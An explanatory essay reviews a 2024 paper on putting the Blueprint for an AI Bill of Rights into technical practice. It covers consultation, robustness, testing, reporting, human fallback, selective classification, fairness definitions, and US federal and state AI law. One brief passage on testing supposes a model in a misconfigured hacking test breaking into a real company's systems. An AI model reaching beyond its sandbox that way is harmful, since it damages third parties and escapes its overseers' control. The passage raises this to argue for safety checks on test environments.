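# Putting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into Technical Practice: The 2024 Paper by Oesterling, Bhalla, Venkatasubramanian and Lakkaraju

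## The Blueprint and the paper written to put it into practice

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper on how companies and governments should build and use automated systems that affect people's lives. The office advises the US president on science and technology, and it published the Blueprint in October 2022 after a year of listening sessions, meetings and written submissions. Despite the name, the document creates no rights. It consists of five principles and a long commentary on them. The principles are:

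- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and be prepared to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: a system should not, without justification, treat people worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another trait that the law protects.
- Data privacy: developers should collect only the data that the context strictly requires, and people should have a say in what happens to data about them.
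- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out in favour of a human where that is appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly fix a problem.

A two-part test settles what falls under these principles. There must be an automated system, and it must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. The office defined an automated system very broadly, as any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, to make or aid decisions, or to collect data about people. It left out only passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. A points formula in a spreadsheet that ranks applicants for public housing therefore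 passes both parts of the test, while a neural network that plays chess passes only the first. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, explained the choice to the journalist Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022): whatever counted as AI in October 2022 might have changed by November. (OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.)

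Most of the document's 73 pages belong to a "technical companion". For each principle, it explains the reasons behind it, what the public should expect of a system, and real laws or practices that already do something similar. The reasons are mostly stories of failure. One company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost bonuses because the system penalised them when other cars cut them off. The expectations are more concrete than most statements of AI ethics, but they don't include techniques for meeting them. For example, the companion calls for both automated and human-led testing without specifying which checks to run.

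The Blueprint opens with a legal disclaimer that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Adopting its principles may not be enough to satisfy existing laws, and law enforcement and national security get further latitude. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* that the nonbinding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". He still thought that critics who called the document toothless had missed the point, because the White House office never had enforcement powers to lend it and any real effect would have to come from federal agencies using their own. A peer-reviewed article from Oxford about the Blueprint, subtitled *In Search of Enaction, at Risk of Inaction*, is more pessimistic and argues that the private sector would probably ignore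 the Blueprint without legislation.

### The paper

Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, start where the companion stops. Operationalizing a principle means turning it into steps that a developer can carry out and someone else can check. They argue that researchers have already worked out many such steps, but that the results are "buried in technical papers" which practitioners struggle to read. So they wrote an overview that gives practitioners a starting point, researchers a list of open problems, and policy makers an account of where their rules require things that nobody yet knows how to build.

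For each of the five principles, the paper gives a plain summary, some examples, the available methods, the complications that generative AI (systems that produce text or images) brings, advice on reporting, and the gaps that remain. It has 15 pages and 85 references, which leaves at most three pages for each principle. Fairness and privacy are each large research fields, so the paper has to be very selective and is not an exhaustive survey. It contains no experiments, and the evidence for the methods it recommends is in the studies it cites.

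Oesterling and colleagues call it a working paper and invite feedback. No revised or formally published version seems to have followed. In March 2026, the preprint record listed a single version, dated 11 July 2024, and no journal reference. There is also no obvious sign of later work that uses the paper, though people inside companies could read a short practitioners' guide without citing it.

The four authors are Alex Oesterling and Usha Bhalla of Harvard's engineering school, Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard Business School, and Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. Venkatasubramanian helped write the Blueprint and advised the White House office from May 2021 to August 2022. He told Hendrix that the aim had always been to couple the principles with specific, actionable guidance, so the paper is partly a continuation of the Blueprint. He is well placed to know what it was meant to require,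 but less well placed to question whether its five principles were the right ones, which the paper takes as given.

The other three came to the subject from machine learning. In December 2024, Lakkaraju was a core organiser of the Regulatable ML workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and Bhalla and Oesterling were student organisers. The workshop's announcement, like the paper, describes a considerable gap between research and regulation and notes that regulatory principles may conflict with one another.

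The Blueprint is not binding, so it is inaccurate for Oesterling and colleagues to write of practitioners who want to "comply with regulation" by following it. A company could adopt every method in the paper without meeting any legal duty by doing so, and could still be breaking an existing statute. The phrase makes better sense if the Blueprint stands for a wider group of rules. The abstract also mentions the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, and a method for explaining a credit decision is the same whichever document prompted it. But the reader then has to check each method against the law that applies, and the paper is not a guide to that law.

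### Uptake before 2025

Two studies provide evidence on whether anyone was following the Blueprint, which is a separate question from whether they were obliged to. Both used data from before the paper appeared, so they cannot measure the paper's effect.

Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, looked at the federal government, the audience with the most reason to listen. Starting in October 2023, they searched the public records of all 15 federal departments for two things: mentions of the Blueprint by name, and work after October 2022 that matched at least one of its principles. Five departments had mentioned it (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs). Twelve had done matching work. (The study names only Interior and Transportation as exceptions, which leaves one department unaccounted for.)

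The gap between five and twelve could mean that departments followed the Blueprint without saying so, or that they were doing similar things anyway. Lage and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, with decent grounds. Health and Human Services had issued a playbook for trustworthy AI in September 2021, a year before the Blueprint. Treasury appointed a responsible-AI official in December 2022 under a plan for carrying out a 2020 executive order, which it had to obey, unlike the Blueprint. They conclude that the Blueprint's impact was somewhere between limited and non-existent.

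That may be slightly too harsh. As they say, an official who takes advice from a White House white paper has no reason to record it. They also left out independent agencies, which took several of the actions Engler had found most promising in his Lawfare article, including the Federal Trade Commission's proposed rules on commercial surveillance. Still, if the Blueprint had been driving much of the work inside departments, more than a third of them would probably have mentioned it.

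There is less evidence about practitioners. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people in the United States who work on data for language technology, such as speech recognition and chatbots, and followed up with a focus group of five. They asked about one of the Blueprint's principles, the protections against algorithmic discrimination. Twenty-eight of the 47 had little or no familiarity with it, and seven knew it very well or extremely well. The sample is small, and it probably overstates familiarity because the researchers recruited partly through networks concerned with fairness in AI, where people presumably know the Blueprint better than those outside.

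Forty-four of the same 47 respondents rated an AI Bill of Rights as at least moderately important, but only 11 had any experience of reducing bias in training data. Several respondents who commented further asked for more concrete guidance on implementation, which the paper set out to provide.

But Cunningham and colleagues' focus group points to a second obstacle that no overview of methods can remove. A language engineer worried that finding bias exposes an employer to costs and reputational damage, and that short contracts give workers little reason to take on hard problems. Participants also expected companies to look first for the most data at the lowest cost. If this is typical, practitioners lack a reason to use the methods at least as much as they lack a readable account of them. The paper's usefulness depends a good deal on which they lack more, and the Blueprint gives them little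 reason to use the methods because it is non-binding.

### Federal retreat and state law

For a while, binding federal action looked likely to supply the reasons. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Oesterling and colleagues say the order built on the Blueprint, but Lage and colleagues describe it as one of a flurry of similar documents that drew attention away from the Blueprint. The order was stronger than the Blueprint because federal agencies have to follow executive orders. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Blueprint had no legal force, so there was nothing to revoke. The web page for its companion is kept in an archive of the Biden White House site, under a banner that labels it historical material "frozen in time".

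Federal policy then turned against state rules as well. In December 2025 Trump signed an order whose stated goals include removing barriers to AI and working with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that opposes the order. EPIC also reports that members of Congress had tried several times to attach a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills, and that every attempt had failed as of August 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but the administration could go to court, as it did over Colorado's.

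Colorado had passed the broadest state law of this kind in 2024. The law imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Trump's December order singled it out by name, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to have the Colorado law declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the suit. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers.

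The provisions the legislature kept resemble the Blueprint's last two principles. Under the new law, a company must give notice before it uses such a tool and provide information within 30 days if the outcome goes against the person. In certain circumstances it must also offer correction of errors and meaningful human review, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The legislature removed the general duty of care and the annual assessments, which resemble the Blueprint's first principle. Developers in Colorado therefore have a stronger legal reason to read the paper's recommendations on explanation and human fallback than those on testing.

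Even those duties may not be enforced on schedule. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules on what "materially influence" means. A court has also halted enforcement of both the old law and the new one. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to request a preliminary injunction, and that the halt lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

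California instead acted through its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people in advance and explain the technology's role if asked. They must also let people opt out, although they can generally avoid this by offering an appeal to a person who has the power to overturn the decision.

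Colorado's law and California's rules both cover less than the Blueprint, which applies to any system that aids a decision. Colorado's law covers only systems that materially influence a decision, and California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. For example, if a program ranks job applicants for a recruiter, who then reads the files and chooses, the Blueprint covers it. Colorado's law probably does too, depending on the attorney general's definition. California's rules probably do not, as long as the recruiter actually makes the choice.

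## Safe systems, reporting and human alternatives

Colorado's legislature dropped the duties that most resembled the Blueprint's first principle, safe and effective systems, and kept some that resemble the fifth, human alternatives. The two principles depend on each other, because even the most carefully tested system will fail some people, who then need a person who can help. Oesterling and colleagues list many methods for the first principle but very few for the fifth.

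### Consulting the people affected

Their advice starts before any data or model exists. A developer should work out whom a system will affect and what those people stand to lose, and then choose a way of involving them. The main traditions differ in who takes part and how much say they get:

- In user-centred design, developers study what users need and try out designs on them. The users of tenant-screening software are landlords, so a developer could do this well and never speak to a tenant.
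- In participatory design, people without technical training contribute to the design directly. The designers treat the imbalance of power between the two sides as part of the problem.
- In value-sensitive design, developers identify the values of everyone affected, including people who never touch the system, and build around them. Here the tenant's privacy would count.

What participants are allowed to change probably matters more than the choice of tradition. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects asked people for input on particular details and left the key design decisions with the researchers. Some projects that were short of time or money used stand-ins for participants, including algorithmic ones.

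Companies seem to be further from the ideal. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 guidance documents to find out why public bodies and civil society groups recommend involving stakeholders. The reasons included giving affected communities more power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies mostly involve people for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. (They recruited 99 of the 130 through a paid research platform that could not filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions.) The compliance motive suggests that companies would consult more widely if the law required it.

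The Blueprint sets a fairly low standard for consultation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked developers to consult people, especially early on, but not to share control with them. Many of the projects that Delgado and colleagues criticise might meet that standard. But the office also wanted developers to publish the concerns people raised and any resulting decisions, which an outsider can check. Oesterling and colleagues ask only for a list of the affected groups, the reasons for considering them, and an account of how they contributed, all of which a company could supply even if the consultation changed nothing.

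### Choosing and reusing data

Training data should represent the people a system will eventually affect. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a film recommender that learns from adults and then suggests unsuitable films to children. Such mismatches are harder to notice when a dataset is reused, because the second user may not know how the first one collected it. A genomics model trained on genetic data that the FBI gathered in criminal investigations would probably reflect the demographic skew of those investigations.

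A system can also reuse its own output. The Blueprint's technical companion describes a police deployment algorithm that learned from past arrests and its own earlier predictions. It kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere.

For high-stakes uses, Oesterling and colleagues recommend that data come with a report on its original context and purpose. This helps honest developers but does not prevent careless reuse. For sensitive data such as criminal records, the White House office went further, saying that developers should reuse the data elsewhere only where the law allows it and the benefits to the people affected outweigh the risks.

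### Three robustness methods

A robust system keeps working when its inputs are hostile or unfamiliar. Oesterling and colleagues recommend two methods for handling hostile inputs and one for unfamiliar ones.

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model against attackers who make tiny changes to an input, such as altering a few pixels of a scanned cheque so that software misreads the amount while a person sees nothing odd. For each training example, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered example with the correct answer. This usually helps against attacks like those in the search, but it doesn't guarantee protection against others.

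Certified robustness supplies a proof, within limits. In randomized smoothing, one of the methods Oesterling and colleagues cite, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, measured as the straight-line distance between the original input and the altered one. (The program has to estimate p from samples, so a small chance of error remains.)

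The certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input will not change the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with. Certificates of this kind do not cover large changes, such as a loan applicant inventing an employer.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is for cases where the data after release differs from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Ordinary training minimises the average error. In DRO, the developer specifies a set of plausible populations and minimises the error on whichever one the model handles worst. If nine in ten training patients come from city hospitals, ordinary training can produce a model that does badly on rural patients and still has a good average. DRO can reduce the error on rural patients, though the average error often rises somewhat. It doesn't guarantee performance on populations outside the set, so the developer has to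 anticipate roughly how future populations will differ.

Oesterling and colleagues want a system's report to state whether its developer used any of these methods. To be useful, the report would also need to specify which attacks the developer trained against, how large a change the certificate covers, and which populations were in the set.

### Testing before and after release

Developers should test edge cases and harmful outputs, and outside auditors should then check the results and look for uses the developer never considered. If a system fails an outside test, Oesterling and colleagues want the provider to tell all users and fix the system or withdraw it. The companion shows the value of outside testing with the example of a proprietary sepsis prediction model adopted by hundreds of US hospitals, which an independent study found performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff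 out with false alarms.

The White House office was more exact about test conditions. Tests should mirror real use as closely as possible, include the people who operate the system, and be repeated where a new deployment differs materially. The developer should also compare the system with the existing procedure, often carried out by a person, and treat that procedure's performance as the minimum standard.

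Oesterling and colleagues regret that developers now spend less time studying systems in controlled environments before release. These environments can also fail. If a developer runs a safety test of a model's hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation, but a misconfiguration leaves it connected to the internet, the model could break into a real company's systems. The test environment for systems that can act on their own therefore needs a safety check before the test begins.

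### The common report

The results should go into a report with a standard structure for every system. The report would describe the type of model, the training data, the intended uses and users, and the outcomes those users should expect. It would also include test results on several datasets, with measures of fairness and privacy, and the provider would keep it up to date. Oesterling and colleagues cite three existing frameworks as examples.

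| Framework | Subject | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | A dataset | Why and how someone collected it, what it contains, how they processed it, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance |
| Model cards | A trained model | Intended uses, test data, performance (including across groups), ethical concerns and known limits |
| SMACTR | A company's internal audit | The scope of the audit, the people involved and affected, the documents collected, the test results, and a plan for dealing with the risks found |

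SMACTR stands for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, which are the stages of the audit. Auditors can use the frameworks together by gathering datasheets and model cards at the collection stage. But an internal audit depends on the company's willingness to examine itself, and the Blueprint also calls for evaluators whose access the company cannot withdraw without good reason.

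Oesterling and colleagues hope that standard reports will let consumers compare systems and choose between them, though they acknowledge that adoption would take regulation and enforcement. This works for someone buying a chatbot subscription, but an applicant for public housing doesn't choose the software that ranks her, so a report helps her mainly if a regulator, journalist or lawyer reads it. Comparison would also require providers to run the same tests on comparable data, which a shared set of headings doesn't ensure.

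### The abstraction objection

In all these methods, a developer examines the system by itself. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that this is a mistake when the goal is fairness. Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. But fairness is a property of whole settings, such as courts and workplaces, and the software is only one part of them.

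Their main example is a tool that scores defendants before trial. Its developer may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds. The judge, however, receives the score as a recommendation. If she follows it only some of the time, or overrides it more often for one race, the guarantee no longer holds, although nobody has touched the software. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap. They describe four more:

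- Portability: moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- Formalism: treating a formula as the full meaning of a contested idea such as fairness.
- Ripple effects: overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- Solutionism: never asking whether the best answer involves technology at all.

The objection also applies to robustness. Selbst and colleagues note that domain adaptation, a family of methods for moving a model to a new setting, represents the new setting only as a change in the statistics of the data. DRO has much the same limit. If judges in the next county face election and worry about headlines, that pressure will affect what happens to defendants but may not appear in the defendants' data.

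Venkatasubramanian co-wrote both papers, but the 2024 one does not cite the 2019 one. The 2024 paper's emphasis on participation answers part of the objection. People who have been through pretrial detention could tell a developer that "failure to appear" in court sometimes reflects poverty more than flight, which would help with the formalism trap. Selbst and colleagues also recommend working with affected groups.

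Participation is much weaker against the other traps. Defendants can't say how judges will use a score, so finding out requires a pilot study with judges. Consultation also comes too late if the decision to build has already been made. Selbst and colleagues would first ask whether a court needs a risk score, given alternatives such as releasing everyone charged with a non-violent offence. Oesterling and colleagues allow for withdrawing a system that fails its tests, but a risk score could pass every test and still be worse than having none. Delgado and colleagues found that most projects leave the key decisions with the researchers, so participants rarely get the chance to reject a system. *Participatory AI* (2025), which argues for a Scandinavian tradition of design, concedes that participation may not be enough where the imbalance of power is severe.

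The Blueprint's companion comes closer to an answer than the 2024 paper does, because it calls for tests that include human operators and a comparison with existing practice. This may be because Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, who wrote the 2019 paper with three others, worked at the White House office while it prepared the Blueprint.

### Three research gaps

Oesterling and colleagues end their discussion of the first principle with three open problems, and progress on them has been uneven.

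The first is automating the collection and cleaning of good data. For language models, developers have automated much of the filtering. Penedo and colleagues, in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), had a language model grade 460,000 web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over a far larger collection. This selects text that makes models more capable, but there is still a wide gap in ensuring that a dataset represents the people a system will judge.

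Hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, is better understood than it was in 2024. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models learn to guess because training and most benchmarks reward lucky guesses and give no credit for "I don't know". They proposed scoring that penalises confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. Better training and access to reference documents can reduce false statements, but neither eliminates them.

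Generated content is easiest to detect when the generator's developer cooperates. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to nudge a model's word choices into a pattern that software can later recognise. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and someone running an openly available model can leave it out. The people Oesterling and colleagues were worried about, those who intend to deceive, can therefore avoid the watermark fairly easily.

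All three are engineering problems. The list omits how to tell whether a consultation made any difference, although the first principle begins with consultation.

### Human alternatives

Oesterling and colleagues call human alternatives "relatively straightforward" to implement. They propose adding an option to choose a person wherever there is an automated system. Their summary of the principle mentions timeliness and training, but their practical advice is mostly about whether users will take up the option, which depends partly on how much explanations raise users' trust in the software. The advice covers little of what happens after a user chooses a person.

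Most of the companion's expectations for human alternatives concern how well they work in practice. The White House office wanted enough staff to review cases promptly, and immediate help where a delay does harm, as with voting or withheld wages. Reviewers should get regular training, including on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The human route should not be unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated one. When a reviewer overturns a decision, the organisation should correct it in every part of the system and undo the consequences.

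In one of the companion's cases, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. She found out what had gone wrong and had access to doctors, but they were afraid to override the system, so an option to speak to a person would not have helped.

Oesterling and colleagues write one sentence about generative AI, which correctly states that the principle stays the same, but applying it is harder. A loan refusal is a single event that an applicant can appeal, whereas someone who gets wrong advice about a benefit from a chatbot may not realize there is anything to appeal. The companion mentions chatbots that pass customers to a support team, which works when the customer notices the problem or the software detects it.

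### Selective classification

Software can also hand cases to a person automatically. In selective classification, a model gives an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. Raising the threshold generally reduces the average error on the cases the model still decides. Oesterling and colleagues recommend the method and warn that it may increase disparities between groups, but this warning deserves more than the half sentence they give it.

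*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective classification, in which a model answers only some cases, on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy improved less or got worse. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a task about hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell.

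This happens because a model can be wrong with high confidence. One of the tasks was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet. The model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence, so a confidence threshold doesn't catch them.

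In a hypothetical case, software decides 1,000 applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Its operator then starts sending the low-confidence ones to people.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when software decides everything | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Cases sent to people | 200 (25%) | 100 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Errors in the cases software keeps | 24 of 600 (4%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 700 (6%) |

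The overall error rate halves, but group B's error rate goes from twice to 4.5 times group A's. Half of group B's cases went to people, which removed 22 of the group's 40 errors. Sending a random half would have removed about 20, so for group B the model's confidence is almost unrelated to whether it is right.

The number of errors in group B depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they decide 10% of their cases wrongly, group B ends up with 28 errors in 200, fewer than if the software decided everything, but if they decide 25% wrongly, it ends up with 43, which is more. At half an hour a case, an agency with 10,000 decisions a month would also have to pay nine or ten full-time reviewers to handle 30% of them. If it hires only three, the waiting list grows, and people in group B are on it twice as often.

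Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examined this two-track process under UK law, using consumer credit as one example. Predictions are less certain for applicants from groups with little credit data, so these applicants face manual review and longer waits more often than others who are just as creditworthy. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination. The loan officer is not obviously a better judge than the model, since she cannot see whether the applicant will repay either. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show her every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, which they consider easier to defend in law. They are unsure whether this would improve her decisions, and people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

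Models sometimes defer at similar rates across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that tracks what school pupils know, the models declined to make a prediction in 19–22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. These figures measure how often the models abstained, while Jones and colleagues were mainly concerned with errors in the predictions that models still make.

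Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that uses a form of distributionally robust optimization to train a model to do well on its worst group. When groups had similar accuracy before the model abstained, abstaining improved accuracy for all of them. But the developer needs to know each person's group during training, which can conflict with data privacy. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also criticizes researchers for usually checking only broad categories, when abstention based on confidence falls hardest on small subgroups within them.

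An institution could also exploit the method. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an organisation cites uncertainty to defer people it would rather not serve. Published waiting times would help to expose this. Oesterling and colleagues do not include them in their reporting advice for human alternatives, which covers when users can ask for a person, which parts of the system that person replaces, and how staff are trained. The companion calls for mean and maximum waits by type of request but not by group, so an agency could publish all these figures without revealing that one group waits twice as long as another.

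## Discrimination and data privacy

Whether unequal waits amount to discrimination depends on what counts as fair, and researchers have proposed many definitions. Oesterling and colleagues advise developers to choose the one that best suits the system and the people it affects, test the system on past data, and intervene if it fails. Five of the definitions matter most here:

- Demographic parity: the system selects the same share of every group.
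- Equality of opportunity: among people who merit a positive decision, the same share of every group gets one.
- Equalized odds: equality of opportunity holds, and among people who don't merit a positive decision, the same share of every group gets one by mistake.
- Individual fairness: similar people get similar outcomes.
- Counterfactual fairness: a person would get the same decision if she belonged to a different group.

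The first three measure group fairness. Oesterling and colleagues illustrate the choice with a company that fills four posts from four age groups, but a larger example makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose 80 people, 20 from each age group, apply for 12 posts. Twenty-four applicants are qualified, 12 in group A and four in each of the other groups, and the company hires only qualified people.

| | Group A | Each of groups B, C and D |
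|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants | 12 | 4 |
| Posts under demographic parity | 3 (25% of the qualified) | 3 (75% of the qualified) |
| Posts under equality of opportunity | 6 (50% of the qualified) | 2 (50% of the qualified) |

Under parity, a qualified person in group A is a third as likely to get a post as a qualified person in another group. Equality of opportunity removes that gap, but 30% of all group A's applicants then get a post, compared with 10% in the other groups. (Equalized odds also holds, since no unqualified person gets a post.) Equality of opportunity also assumes that the company's definition of "qualified" is sound. If the company's test favours group A for reasons unrelated to the job, the hiring will be unfair in the same way.

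Individual fairness would give 24 equally qualified people the same chance at the 12 posts, for example through a lottery. On average, that also produces a split of six, two, two and two. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as similar.

Oesterling and colleagues consider counterfactual fairness met if arbitrarily changing an applicant's age does not change the recommendation. This omits part of the definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which also requires changing whatever the attribute causes. If a 60-year-old has 35 years of experience, changing only her age to 30 describes a person who cannot exist. A system that ignores age but rewards experience passes the simpler test but can fail the full one, which requires a causal model of how age affects everything else. People may reasonably disagree about that model.

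### Two impossibility results

Some of these definitions conflict with other things people want from a prediction, and Oesterling and colleagues do not cite the two best-known proofs of this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), considered three conditions. Scores should match the actual proportion of positive cases in every group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out negative. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same proportion of positive cases.

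Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It follows from an identity that holds within any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, v is the share of people the software labels qualified who really are, and t is the share of qualified people it labels qualified. Suppose the software screens the 80 applicants, and v and t are both 75% in every group.

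- In group A, it finds 9 of the 12 qualified people and wrongly passes 3 of the 8 unqualified ones, or 37.5%.
- In group B, it finds 3 of the 4 qualified people and wrongly passes 1 of the 16 unqualified ones, or about 6%.

The gap comes entirely from the groups' different shares of qualified people (60% and 20%). The developer can close it only by letting v or t differ between the groups, or by making no mistakes.

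In the Blueprint, the White House office asked developers to test for disparities with a broad set of measures, including parity and calibration (the first of Kleinberg's conditions). Almost any real system will fail some of these tests. The office also asked organisations to document each disparity and justify continuing to use the system, which is therefore more workable than requiring a system to pass every test.

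### Interventions before, during and after training

Before training, a developer can collect more data on an underrepresented group or give its examples more weight. If 200 of 1,000 examples come from group B, counting each of them four times gives them the same total weight as the other 800. Reweighting adds no new information, though, and doesn't correct biased records.

The developer can add a penalty for unfairness, so that training minimises error + λ × disparity. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, the disparity usually shrinks and the error usually grows.

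After training, the developer can adjust the outputs, for example by requiring a score of 600 from group A and 570 from group B. This works even on a model bought from someone else, but the operator has to know each person's group when making the decision. It can also be illegal. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Oesterling and colleagues recommend these adjustments in general terms, with hiring as their main example, and don't warn that they can be illegal.

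Most of these methods assume a system that makes decisions about people. A model that writes stories has no selection rate to compare, even if every nurse in its stories is a woman. Oesterling and colleagues suggest further training or careful prompts to reduce bias in such models, but they note that neither guarantees an unbiased model and that users can easily undo both.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

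Oesterling and colleagues think that whether a system should receive sensitive attributes depends on its purpose. Software that grades essays should probably not have access to the writers' identities, while a programme that awards need-based scholarships may be fairer if it uses applicants' demographics.

The White House office was more restrictive, saying that developers should avoid using demographic information directly except to test for or counter discrimination. It said they should keep testing data separate from the data the system uses. They should also look for proxies, which are attributes that correlate closely with demographic ones, and remove them where possible.

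The paper seriously errs in omitting proxies for protected traits, because without them, leaving out race and sex sounds like a solution. The White House office described a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Another system charged more to refinance the student loans of people who had attended historically Black colleges. The office's advice to remove proxies is hard to follow strictly, since experience is a proxy for age and few employers would remove it. For such cases, the office advised employers to avoid giving the proxy undue weight and to monitor the results.

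### Three gaps and a use for multiplicity

The first gap that Oesterling and colleagues identify is how to balance fairness and accuracy. Researchers can calculate how much accuracy is lost at each value of λ, but someone still has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a smaller disparity. More research won't settle that because, as they acknowledge, it is a political and ethical question.

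The second gap they identify is that a system can do well on a fairness metric without being fair. In one of the Blueprint's cases, a healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to predict their future needs. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower priority. A fairness test that compared errors in predicted cost could have missed this. Oesterling and colleagues recommend asking the people affected what fairness means to them, which partly answers the abstraction objection. The White House office added a more specific check of whether the quantity a system predicts is a valid measure of what matters.

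The third gap is predictive multiplicity, in which several equally accurate models give different decisions for the same person. Two loan models that are each correct for 90% of applicants can disagree on up to 20% of them if their errors fall on different people. Oesterling and colleagues ask how to decide which model is fairer when only one would result in a loan for a particular person, and they leave the question open.

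The Blueprint partly addresses the problem of multiplicity by telling developers to "evaluate multiple models and select the one that has the least adverse impact". Multiplicity is also an opportunity, because a developer who can choose among equally accurate models can reduce disparity without losing accuracy. It is odd that a guide to the Blueprint leaves this out.

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A plaintiff first shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the firm can then defend it as a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the firm equally well and does less harm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects this last step to multiplicity, because when many models are equally accurate,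 some are likely to have less disparate impact.

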